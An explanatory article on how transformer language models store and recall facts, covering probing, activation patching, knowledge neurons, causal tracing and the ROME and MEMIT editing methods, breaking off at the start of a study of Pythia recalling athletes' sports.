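# How transformers store and recall facts, and why they are unreliable judges of what they know

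## What it means for a transformer to store a fact

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Given "The capital of France is", a decent model ranks "Paris" first. It can do this without an encyclopedia or search tool, so whatever makes it rank Paris above Lyon must be in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone are called its parametric knowledge.

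A language model's facts are stored in its weights. Nobody typed them in, and no line of the model's file reads "France, capital, Paris". A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked, or state a falsehood as confidently as a truth. Almost all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017, so this section starts with how a transformer processes text.

### From five words to a probability

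The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text it works with. Short, common words are usually one token each, while it splits rarer ones into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google whose vectors have 2,560 entries and pass through 34 layers.

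From this point on, every token position has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The vector at "France" after layer 20 is the original vector for the word plus everything the twenty layers have added.

Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention heads copy information to the current position from earlier positions, never from later ones. So the vector at "France" can take in information from "capital" but not from "is", while the vector at "is", the last in the prompt, can draw on the whole sentence. The MLP layer processes each position separately.

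After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the probability of a token w is

p(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h)

where h is the final vector at "is", u_w is the output vector for w, and the sum runs over all tokens v. If h points more towards the output vector for "Paris" than towards any other, Paris comes out on top. To write a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

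None of this yet says where Paris comes from. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, build a toy MLP layer that holds exactly one fact, that Michael Jordan plays basketball. They suppose that one direction in the vector space, M, stands for the first name Michael, another, J, for the surname Jordan, and a third, B, for basketball, all nearly perpendicular to each other. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector E by a large matrix, adds a constant to each result, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second large matrix. Let one row of the first matrix be M + J and its constant −1. That row's output, the value of one "neuron", is

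n = max(0, (M + J) · E − 1)

The product is 2 and n is 1 for a vector that carries both names. For a vector that carries only one of them, as with Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, the product is 1 and n is 0. If the matching column of the second matrix is B, the layer adds basketball to the vector only when both names are present. An attention head must first have copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", since the MLP sees one position at a time. The same column could also carry the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. Researchers often describe MLP layers this way, as key-value memories in which the row is the key and the column is the value.

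The toy is far neater than any real network, but real MLP layers do have room to store many facts. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the vectors have 12,288 entries and each of the two matrices in an MLP layer has about 604 million weights. The 96 layers together hold about 116 billion MLP weights, roughly two-thirds of the model's 175 billion. There is also some evidence of the toy's last step in real models. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an MLP layer that adds a component pointing from the topic of the prompt towards its answer, after which the answer outranks the topic for the first time. The paper does not claim that deep layers always work this way, and it calls for each one to be examined separately.

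### How training puts facts there

The weights start out random. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and, at every position, gives a probability for each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p (using the natural logarithm), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was Paris, the penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight to lower the penalty, and the program moves each one a tiny step in that direction.

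Sentences linking Paris to France recur in the training text, so the training steps that favour Paris add up. No one gives the model a list of facts or marks which sentences are true, and the same procedure teaches it spelling, grammar and popular errors. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how a model learns to tell two contexts apart when doing so improves its predictions. For example, texts about the Golden Gate Bridge continue differently from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge, so separating the two reduces the model's prediction error. Training does not reward storing each fact separately, so a fact can depend on weights in many layers, and each of those weights can also serve many other facts.

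### The first test of what models know

Most research on the subject uses simple facts with three parts: a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an attribute (Paris). Databases have long stored facts in this form, and Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues used it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to test whether a language model could be used in place of a database. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one sentence template per relation and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words.

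The best performer was BERT-large, a 2018 Google model with 340 million weights that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. On 34,039 facts covering 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database, it ranked the right word first 32.3 per cent of the time. A conventional system scored 33.8 per cent, but it extracted facts from sentences known to contain them and had generous help in matching names. BERT did much better on relations that pair one subject with one attribute, such as capitals (74.5 per cent), than on relations where a subject can have several attributes and an attribute can belong to several subjects (24.3 per cent). On a separate set of birth dates, it scored 1.4 per cent.

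The 32.3 is less impressive next to another of their baselines, which scored 22.0 by ignoring the subject and always ranking the relation's most common answer in the test data first. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together rather than anything like the fact. Later tests gave some support to this concern. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted a negation into the sentences or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that such changes sharply reduced BERT's accuracy and that the model could predict some answers from surface cues.

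The test could also underestimate what the model has stored. A poorly worded template may miss a fact that a better one would elicit, and *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt drastically improve results. BERT is long obsolete, but the same difficulty remains, because a model can answer correctly without having stored the fact itself and can answer wrongly even when it has.

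### Probing, patching and editing

Looking inside the model seems the obvious way out, and researchers have three main ways of doing it.

Probing means training a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. For example, one might train a classifier to tell which country a city is in, using the vectors at the last token of thousands of city names. If it succeeds on cities it has not seen, the information is present in the vectors. But the model may not use that information, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that information a probe can decode need not be in a form that later layers can use. The probe may also succeed for the wrong reason. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a classifier that seems to detect grammatical categories may instead be identifying the word and inferring the category from it. A more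 complex probe is more likely to mislead because it can work out things that the network never computes, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews.

A quicker way to read a vector is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the words it ranks highest. Lincroft and colleagues show that, in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 vector at "Tower". A lens can also miss information that the vector contains and the model uses. For prompts that asked for a word's opposite, Zahedi and colleagues found that a refined version of the lens mostly failed to show the word at its own position in the early and middle layers. Yet copying in the whole vector from a prompt with a different word changed the answer to fit that word in 80 per cent of cases.

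Activation patching means copying a vector from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one chosen vector replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model handles language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate where it handles the relation.

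If patching in one vector restores an answer, that vector was sufficient for it. To test whether a vector is necessary, the experimenter patches a wrong vector into a run that would otherwise produce the correct answer. The two tests can disagree. Restoring one component achieves nothing if the answer also needs another that is still broken, and breaking one does no visible harm if another can do the same job. Real models contain such backups, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss when another component failed. The conclusions hold only for the kinds of prompt compared, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that they could also change with the way of corrupting the prompt and the measure of success.

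Even a clean patching result does not show where a fact is stored. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma five examples of countries with their capitals and then asked about Russia. When they replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan, the model answered "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21. From layer 22, it answered "Moscow" again, because the information needed for the answer had already been copied to later positions. This is good evidence of when that information moves, but it does not show which layer supplied the capital. Patching at the lowest layer is equivalent to typing "Japan" in place of "Russia", so the answer changes even though the model has not looked up any capital yet. At higher layers, the copied vector contains everything the layers below have added, and the patch does not distinguish which of them added Tokyo.

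Editing changes a model's weights directly. If a change to one layer makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that does not necessarily mean the layer stored the tower's location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the same editing method at nine layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using 652 facts. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible shift towards the new answer. The researchers also used a form of patching to estimate how much each layer mattered for each fact. Beyond what the choice of layer explained, these estimates explained an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation in editing success. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

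Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broader behaviour, truthful answering, in a 7-billion-weight model. They used probing to pick the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false. A simple adjustment at those heads made the model more truthful, and the same adjustment at random heads had much less effect. But when they used training to search for the best possible adjustment, 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe. The experiment concerns truthfulness in general, so it can't establish where a model stores a particular fact about Paris. It does show that a successful edit is weak evidence of location, because an edit can add a new route to an answer without changing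 the old one.

Showing that a fact is stored in a particular place therefore requires several methods, and a more precise target than "the fact". Single neurons are poor candidates because in real models they rarely respond to only one thing. Many researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the model's vector space that correspond to recognisable concepts. A space of 12,288 dimensions has room for only 12,288 mutually perpendicular directions, but Sanderson and Sun cite an estimate that it has room for more than 40 billion if they need only be 85 degrees apart. A model can thus represent far more features than it has dimensions if it lets them overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few active features from a very long list. By mid-2024 they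 had applied this method to models with billions of weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The best-known feature found this way, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of the method, including dead features, duplicates, and features that change when the autoencoder starts from a different random seed.

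### Four meanings of "the model knows it"

Much confusion about these experiments comes from the word "knows". To say that a model knows that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may mean only that its weights hold this fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for this by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer and checking whether it can supply the rest. If it can, the fact counts as encoded.

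Storing a fact may also mean that the model can recall it when a question is worded differently from the training text. A model that can complete the passage about Oasis may well fail to answer "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", because the question starts with the club instead of the band. The same model may easily pick Oasis from a list of four bands. This is recognition, which requires less than recall because the answer is already given. The definition that Petroni and colleagues used in 2019 tested recall with a single wording, so a failure could mean either that the fact was missing or that the model had stored it but could not retrieve it from that wording.

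The remaining sense is whether the model can tell that it has the fact. People often can, and will say that they would know a name if they heard it. A model would have to show this ability through its behavior, for instance by declining to answer when it lacks the fact, or by giving confidence figures that match how often it is right (calibration). A model could have the fact in the other three senses and still lack this ability. It could complete the passage, answer the question and pick Oasis from the list, and still name, with equal confidence, the first band to play at a club that never existed.

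## Finding and rewriting single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers went from describing MLP layers as memories to rewriting single facts in them. They worked with BERT, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are small by today's standards. GPT-2 XL, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The edits worked, but later researchers have disputed how much their success reveals about where a model stores a fact.

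### Neurons as keys and values

Sanderson and Sun's Michael Jordan neuron is a simple case of a formula that fits every MLP layer. Leaving out the constants, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

where x is the vector at one token position, the key k_i holds the input weights of neuron i, the value v_i holds its output weights, and f sets negative numbers to zero or close to it. There are typically four neurons for every entry of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

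The formula holds by construction, whether or not the keys and values mean anything to a human reader. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated whether they do in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons from each layer, found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as sentence beginnings that end in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers had more to do with meaning, and one neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

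The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues used the model's output step to turn each value into a ranking of words, then checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the key's strongest trigger in the training text. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. The rate rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but still low. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not any single neuron's top word, so a layer's output is usually a blend of values.

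Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless looked for neurons tied to particular facts. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each, and gave every neuron a score for every fact:

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the researchers fix its activation at z, and P′ is the slope of P. The score adds up the slope as the activation goes from zero to normal. For one neuron on its own, the exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

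For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most wordings of it. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864, but they had adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative than this count. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

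Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, and never when they edited random neurons.

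### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked at whole layers instead. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model. An example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns. The third run has the same noise, but at one layer and one token position the researchers put the saved vector back and let the model compute the rest from there. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it restores:

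indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

They did this for 1,000 facts that the model could already complete. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent with noise. Unsurprisingly, restoring a vector late in the network at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, since the model's answer is computed from there. The new finding was that restoring a single vector earlier in the network, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

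Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of the attention heads separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, when the window was centred on layer 17, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring it around layer 32 had the largest effect, raising the average probability from 8.5 to 16.5 per cent.

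Like the patch that made Gemma answer "Tokyo", these figures alone do not show which component looks up the fact. To narrow it down, the researchers froze the MLP outputs at the subject token at their noisy values and then restored clean vectors as before. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers largely kept it. This suggests that a low-layer vector can produce the answer only after the middle MLP layers add something to it, and that by the higher layers they have already done so. Freezing the attention outputs made no such difference.

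From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers add stored properties of the subject at its last token and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first token of the product's name. When the researchers picked the best window of MLP layers and the best position for each fact separately, the probability rose to 23.6 per cent on average, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best single combination used for all facts. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the 23.6 per cent figure somewhat, but the peak still seems to fall in different places for different facts.

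### How ROME rewrites a fact

If this account is right, we should be able to write a new fact into a single middle layer. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. ROME changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer. This matrix, W, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treated W as a linear associative memory, a matrix that returns a value v_i when multiplied by the matching key k_i. Here a key is the whole list of the layer's neuron activations, whereas Geva and colleagues had one key per neuron.

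Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how one matrix can hold many key-value pairs. If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying the matrix W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ by a key returns that key's value exactly, because the terms for all the other keys become zero. The matrix can hold more pairs if the keys aren't all perpendicular, but the values it returns will then contain some error.

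For example, to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the researchers first find the Space Needle's key, k\*. They run the model on short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at the last token in the chosen layer, and average them. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

Next, an optimiser searches for the value, v\*. It tries out vectors in place of the layer's output at that token and looks for one that minimises

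−log P(Paris | prompt) + D

again averaged over random opening texts. D measures how far the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" have moved from the original ones. This term discourages vectors that get "Paris" out of the model by changing what it takes the Space Needle to be. No weights have changed at this point.

The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise behaves as much like the old one as possible. Let the columns of K and V be the keys and values already in the layer. The problem is to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit without this constraint, which means that

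WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Nobody has a list of the real keys, so the researchers estimate C from the model's activations on Wikipedia text. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

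The formula also determines what happens to other subjects. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it, as measured by C⁻¹. If C is the identity matrix and both keys have length one, a key with an overlap of 0.6 receives 60 per cent of the change. An edit can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys. It can also fail to carry over to another name for the same subject, if that name produces a very different key.

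### Results on CounterFact

To measure the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. The edits get three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure for rephrased prompts. Other prompts are about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct, and specificity is the share of these where the model still gives that answer the higher probability. The table gives all three scores as percentages, for 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J.

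| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
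| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning, or training the layer further on the new fact, usually makes the model give the new answer but also changes its answers for many neighbouring subjects. Limiting how much the weights can change protects those other answers, but the model then fails to give the new answer on about half the rephrased prompts. ROME largely avoids both problems. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL described him working with a fellow physician and gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same answer as before the edit.

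These scores are fairly lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's first choice. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but 62.7 on rephrased ones. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They judged ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

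Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and positions in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation peaked at the 18th layer, close to where tracing had found the largest MLP effect. They took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. The same group followed it with MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports can handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. It spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, and 10,000 edits took about nine hours in the tests that *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) describes. For each layer, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update as

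Δ = (M − WN)Nᵀ(C + NNᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of N are the keys of the new facts and the columns of M are their target values.

ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly. MEMIT, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, only finds the best least-squares compromise between new and old pairs, which allows a single formula for a whole batch. With one new fact, ROME moves the layer's output all the way to the target, while the MEMIT formula moves it a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way, where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*.

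In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers used ROME and MEMIT to make one edit after another in GPT-J. MEMIT's efficacy was somewhat lower, as expected from its softer constraint, but the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. With both methods, answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse as the number of edits grew. A single edit has little effect on other facts in the CounterFact tests, but these small effects add up over many edits.

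### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

If an edit works because it changes the place where the model stores a fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction fact by fact with their edits to GPT-J. At each layer, they compared ROME's success with the share of the lost probability they recovered by restoring the MLP outputs of five layers around that layer.

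The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and almost all of that overlapped with the choice of layer. Edits within layers 4 to 9 also changed many facts that tracing had placed elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

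ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other goals and editing methods. Instead of inserting a false answer, they erased the true one, strengthened it, made the model give the answer it had produced under noise, or made it give the true answer to a noisy prompt. They did this with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, which is the task most like tracing. Knowing where tracing had found a fact was of almost no help even in erasing it.

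These results fit part of the original account. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, which would explain why edits work at several of them. But ROME also worked far from the middle, at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28. Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows which vectors carry information about a fact, and that it rightly drew attention to the last token of the subject, but they treat where best to intervene as a separate question.

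### Are knowledge neurons about knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same methods to grammar. Using the attribution method of Dai and colleagues, they found one BERT neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and in the same top layers. With causal tracing, they found no division between an early MLP site and a late attention site for grammatical agreement or for many facts.

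This shows that neither method picks out anything peculiar to facts, though MLP layers could still hold both facts and grammar. The neurons' weak influence is a more serious problem. Switching off the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. It also made the word "scattered" less likely, though "scattered" only tends to come before plurals and does not require one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together. They also cite success rates between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent for editing facts through knowledge neurons, depending on the model and dataset.

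Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms, a harder test than rephrasing. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Across larger sets of such tests, ROME changed the original statement more than 96 per cent of the time but did much worse on reversals and synonyms. They therefore describe the contents of MLP layers as "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

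That may be too much to expect of an edit. Meng and colleagues had already noted that GPT-2 XL stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports the same for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and its reverse. If the unedited model does not connect the two directions, there is little reason to expect an edit to one to change the other. ROME's formula predicts the synonym failures if "tooth pain" produces a very different key from "toothache". These failures show that ROME's edits are tied to a particular wording of the subject, which is less than most people mean by knowing something.

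*Knowledge Localization* (2024) questions whether each fact has its own fixed set of neurons. It calls facts that fit this assumption consistent and those that don't inconsistent, and reports that inconsistent facts are widespread. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons shared by most wordings of a fact, so their method would tend to hide differences between wordings. The paper proposes that neurons are associated with queries rather than facts, and that the model selects among them dynamically. An editing method based on this proposal beat two baselines by 8 and 9 per cent at erasing facts from the newer Llama-3-8B, though a successful edit is only indirect evidence of how facts are stored.

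Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject their suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change its behaviour. They think researchers have studied too small a part of the model, and that an account of attention as well as MLP layers would lead to better control.

### Does an edit replace the old fact?

In the layer it edits, ROME replaces the old output for a fact rather than adding a stronger competitor to it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes the new matrix as the old one plus a rank-one matrix. When the input matches k\* exactly, the added matrix cancels the layer's old output and puts v\* in its place. When the input has no overlap with k\*, the layer's output doesn't change.

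ROME changes the weights of one layer and leaves the others as they were. Meng and colleagues had to restore ten MLP layers together to see a clear effect, which suggests that several layers contribute to a typical answer. The unedited layers still add what they added before, except where the altered vector changes their input, and ROME optimises v\* to produce the new answer despite their contributions. Hase and colleagues likewise suggest that an edit to one layer can override information built up over five or ten others, though they left this for later work to test. Experiments on Llama and Qwen models have since found several separate sets of layers that can each yield the same fact.

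The behaviour of edited models mostly supports the same conclusion. A model that still outputs "dentist" for tooth pain has kept the old association and can retrieve it through another key. The Ottawa example is weaker evidence, because the edit may never have affected the reverse fact. Wang and Veitch's results with randomly chosen attention heads are also consistent with this conclusion.

ROME's edits can also be traced and reversed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes how one can identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of the update, and the changed relation from the edited matrix. Anyone who has the added matrix can subtract it to restore all the original weights, including those that led the model to place the Space Needle in Seattle.

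## How Pythia looks up the sports of 1,500 athletes

Causal tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and the editing experiments showed that edits at many layers can insert a new fact. Neither explains how a model gets from a name to the requested attribute. Geva, Bastings and colleagues described a general sequence of steps by which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind tried to explain one of these steps neuron by neuron and mostly failed.

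### From a name to an answer in three steps

The model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In a step called entity enrichment, the MLPs in the early layers add many stored attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the name. The relation "is owned by" comes after the name, so it can't affect which attributes the MLPs add. Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, "by". Attention heads in later layers then copy the matching attribute from "Music" to "by".

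The evidence for the movements between tokens comes from a method called attention knockout. At position t, an attention head outputs a weighted sum over the positions k up to t:

output_t = Σ_k α_tk W x_k, where α_tk = exp(s_tk) / Σ_j exp(s_tj)

Here x_k is the vector at position k, W is the head's own matrix, and the scores s_tk determine how much the head copies from each position. Setting s_tk to minus infinity makes α_tk zero, so the head copies nothing from k to t. Geva and colleagues did this for every head in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, because the information could otherwise get through at a nearby layer. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it normally completed correctly.

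Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation before the attribute. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

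To test for enrichment, the researchers used the logit lens to list the 50 top-ranked words for each vector. They then measured what share of these words, excluding common ones, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. The average of the name's initial token vectors scored 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL. At layer 40, the list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The lists also contained errors, such as "Thailand" and "Bangkok" for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president. Removing the outputs of ten early MLP layers at the name's last token cut the share by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent.

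For the last step, they looked at what each attention layer added to the final token. In 68.2 per cent of prompts, the model's eventual answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was only about 1,000, so the attention layers were doing more than passing on a word that already stood out. When the researchers blocked the subject, the share for attention layers fell to 30.2 per cent. They also found that some heads hold facts themselves. In about 30 per cent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head already linked a token of the subject's name to the answer.

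The logit lens only approximates what a vector contains, but the knockouts don't depend on it and point to the same layers. The sequence may not be the same in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token in models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba.

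### Cutting Pythia down to five MLP layers

In December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of the enrichment step in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They chose a narrow task, recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

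The researchers kept 1,500 athletes from a larger Wikidata list, all of whom Pythia matched to the right sport with a probability above 50 per cent. Such a filter can let in lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes it had no facts about, it would be right about 333 times. The researchers hoped the 50 per cent threshold would exclude most of these cases.

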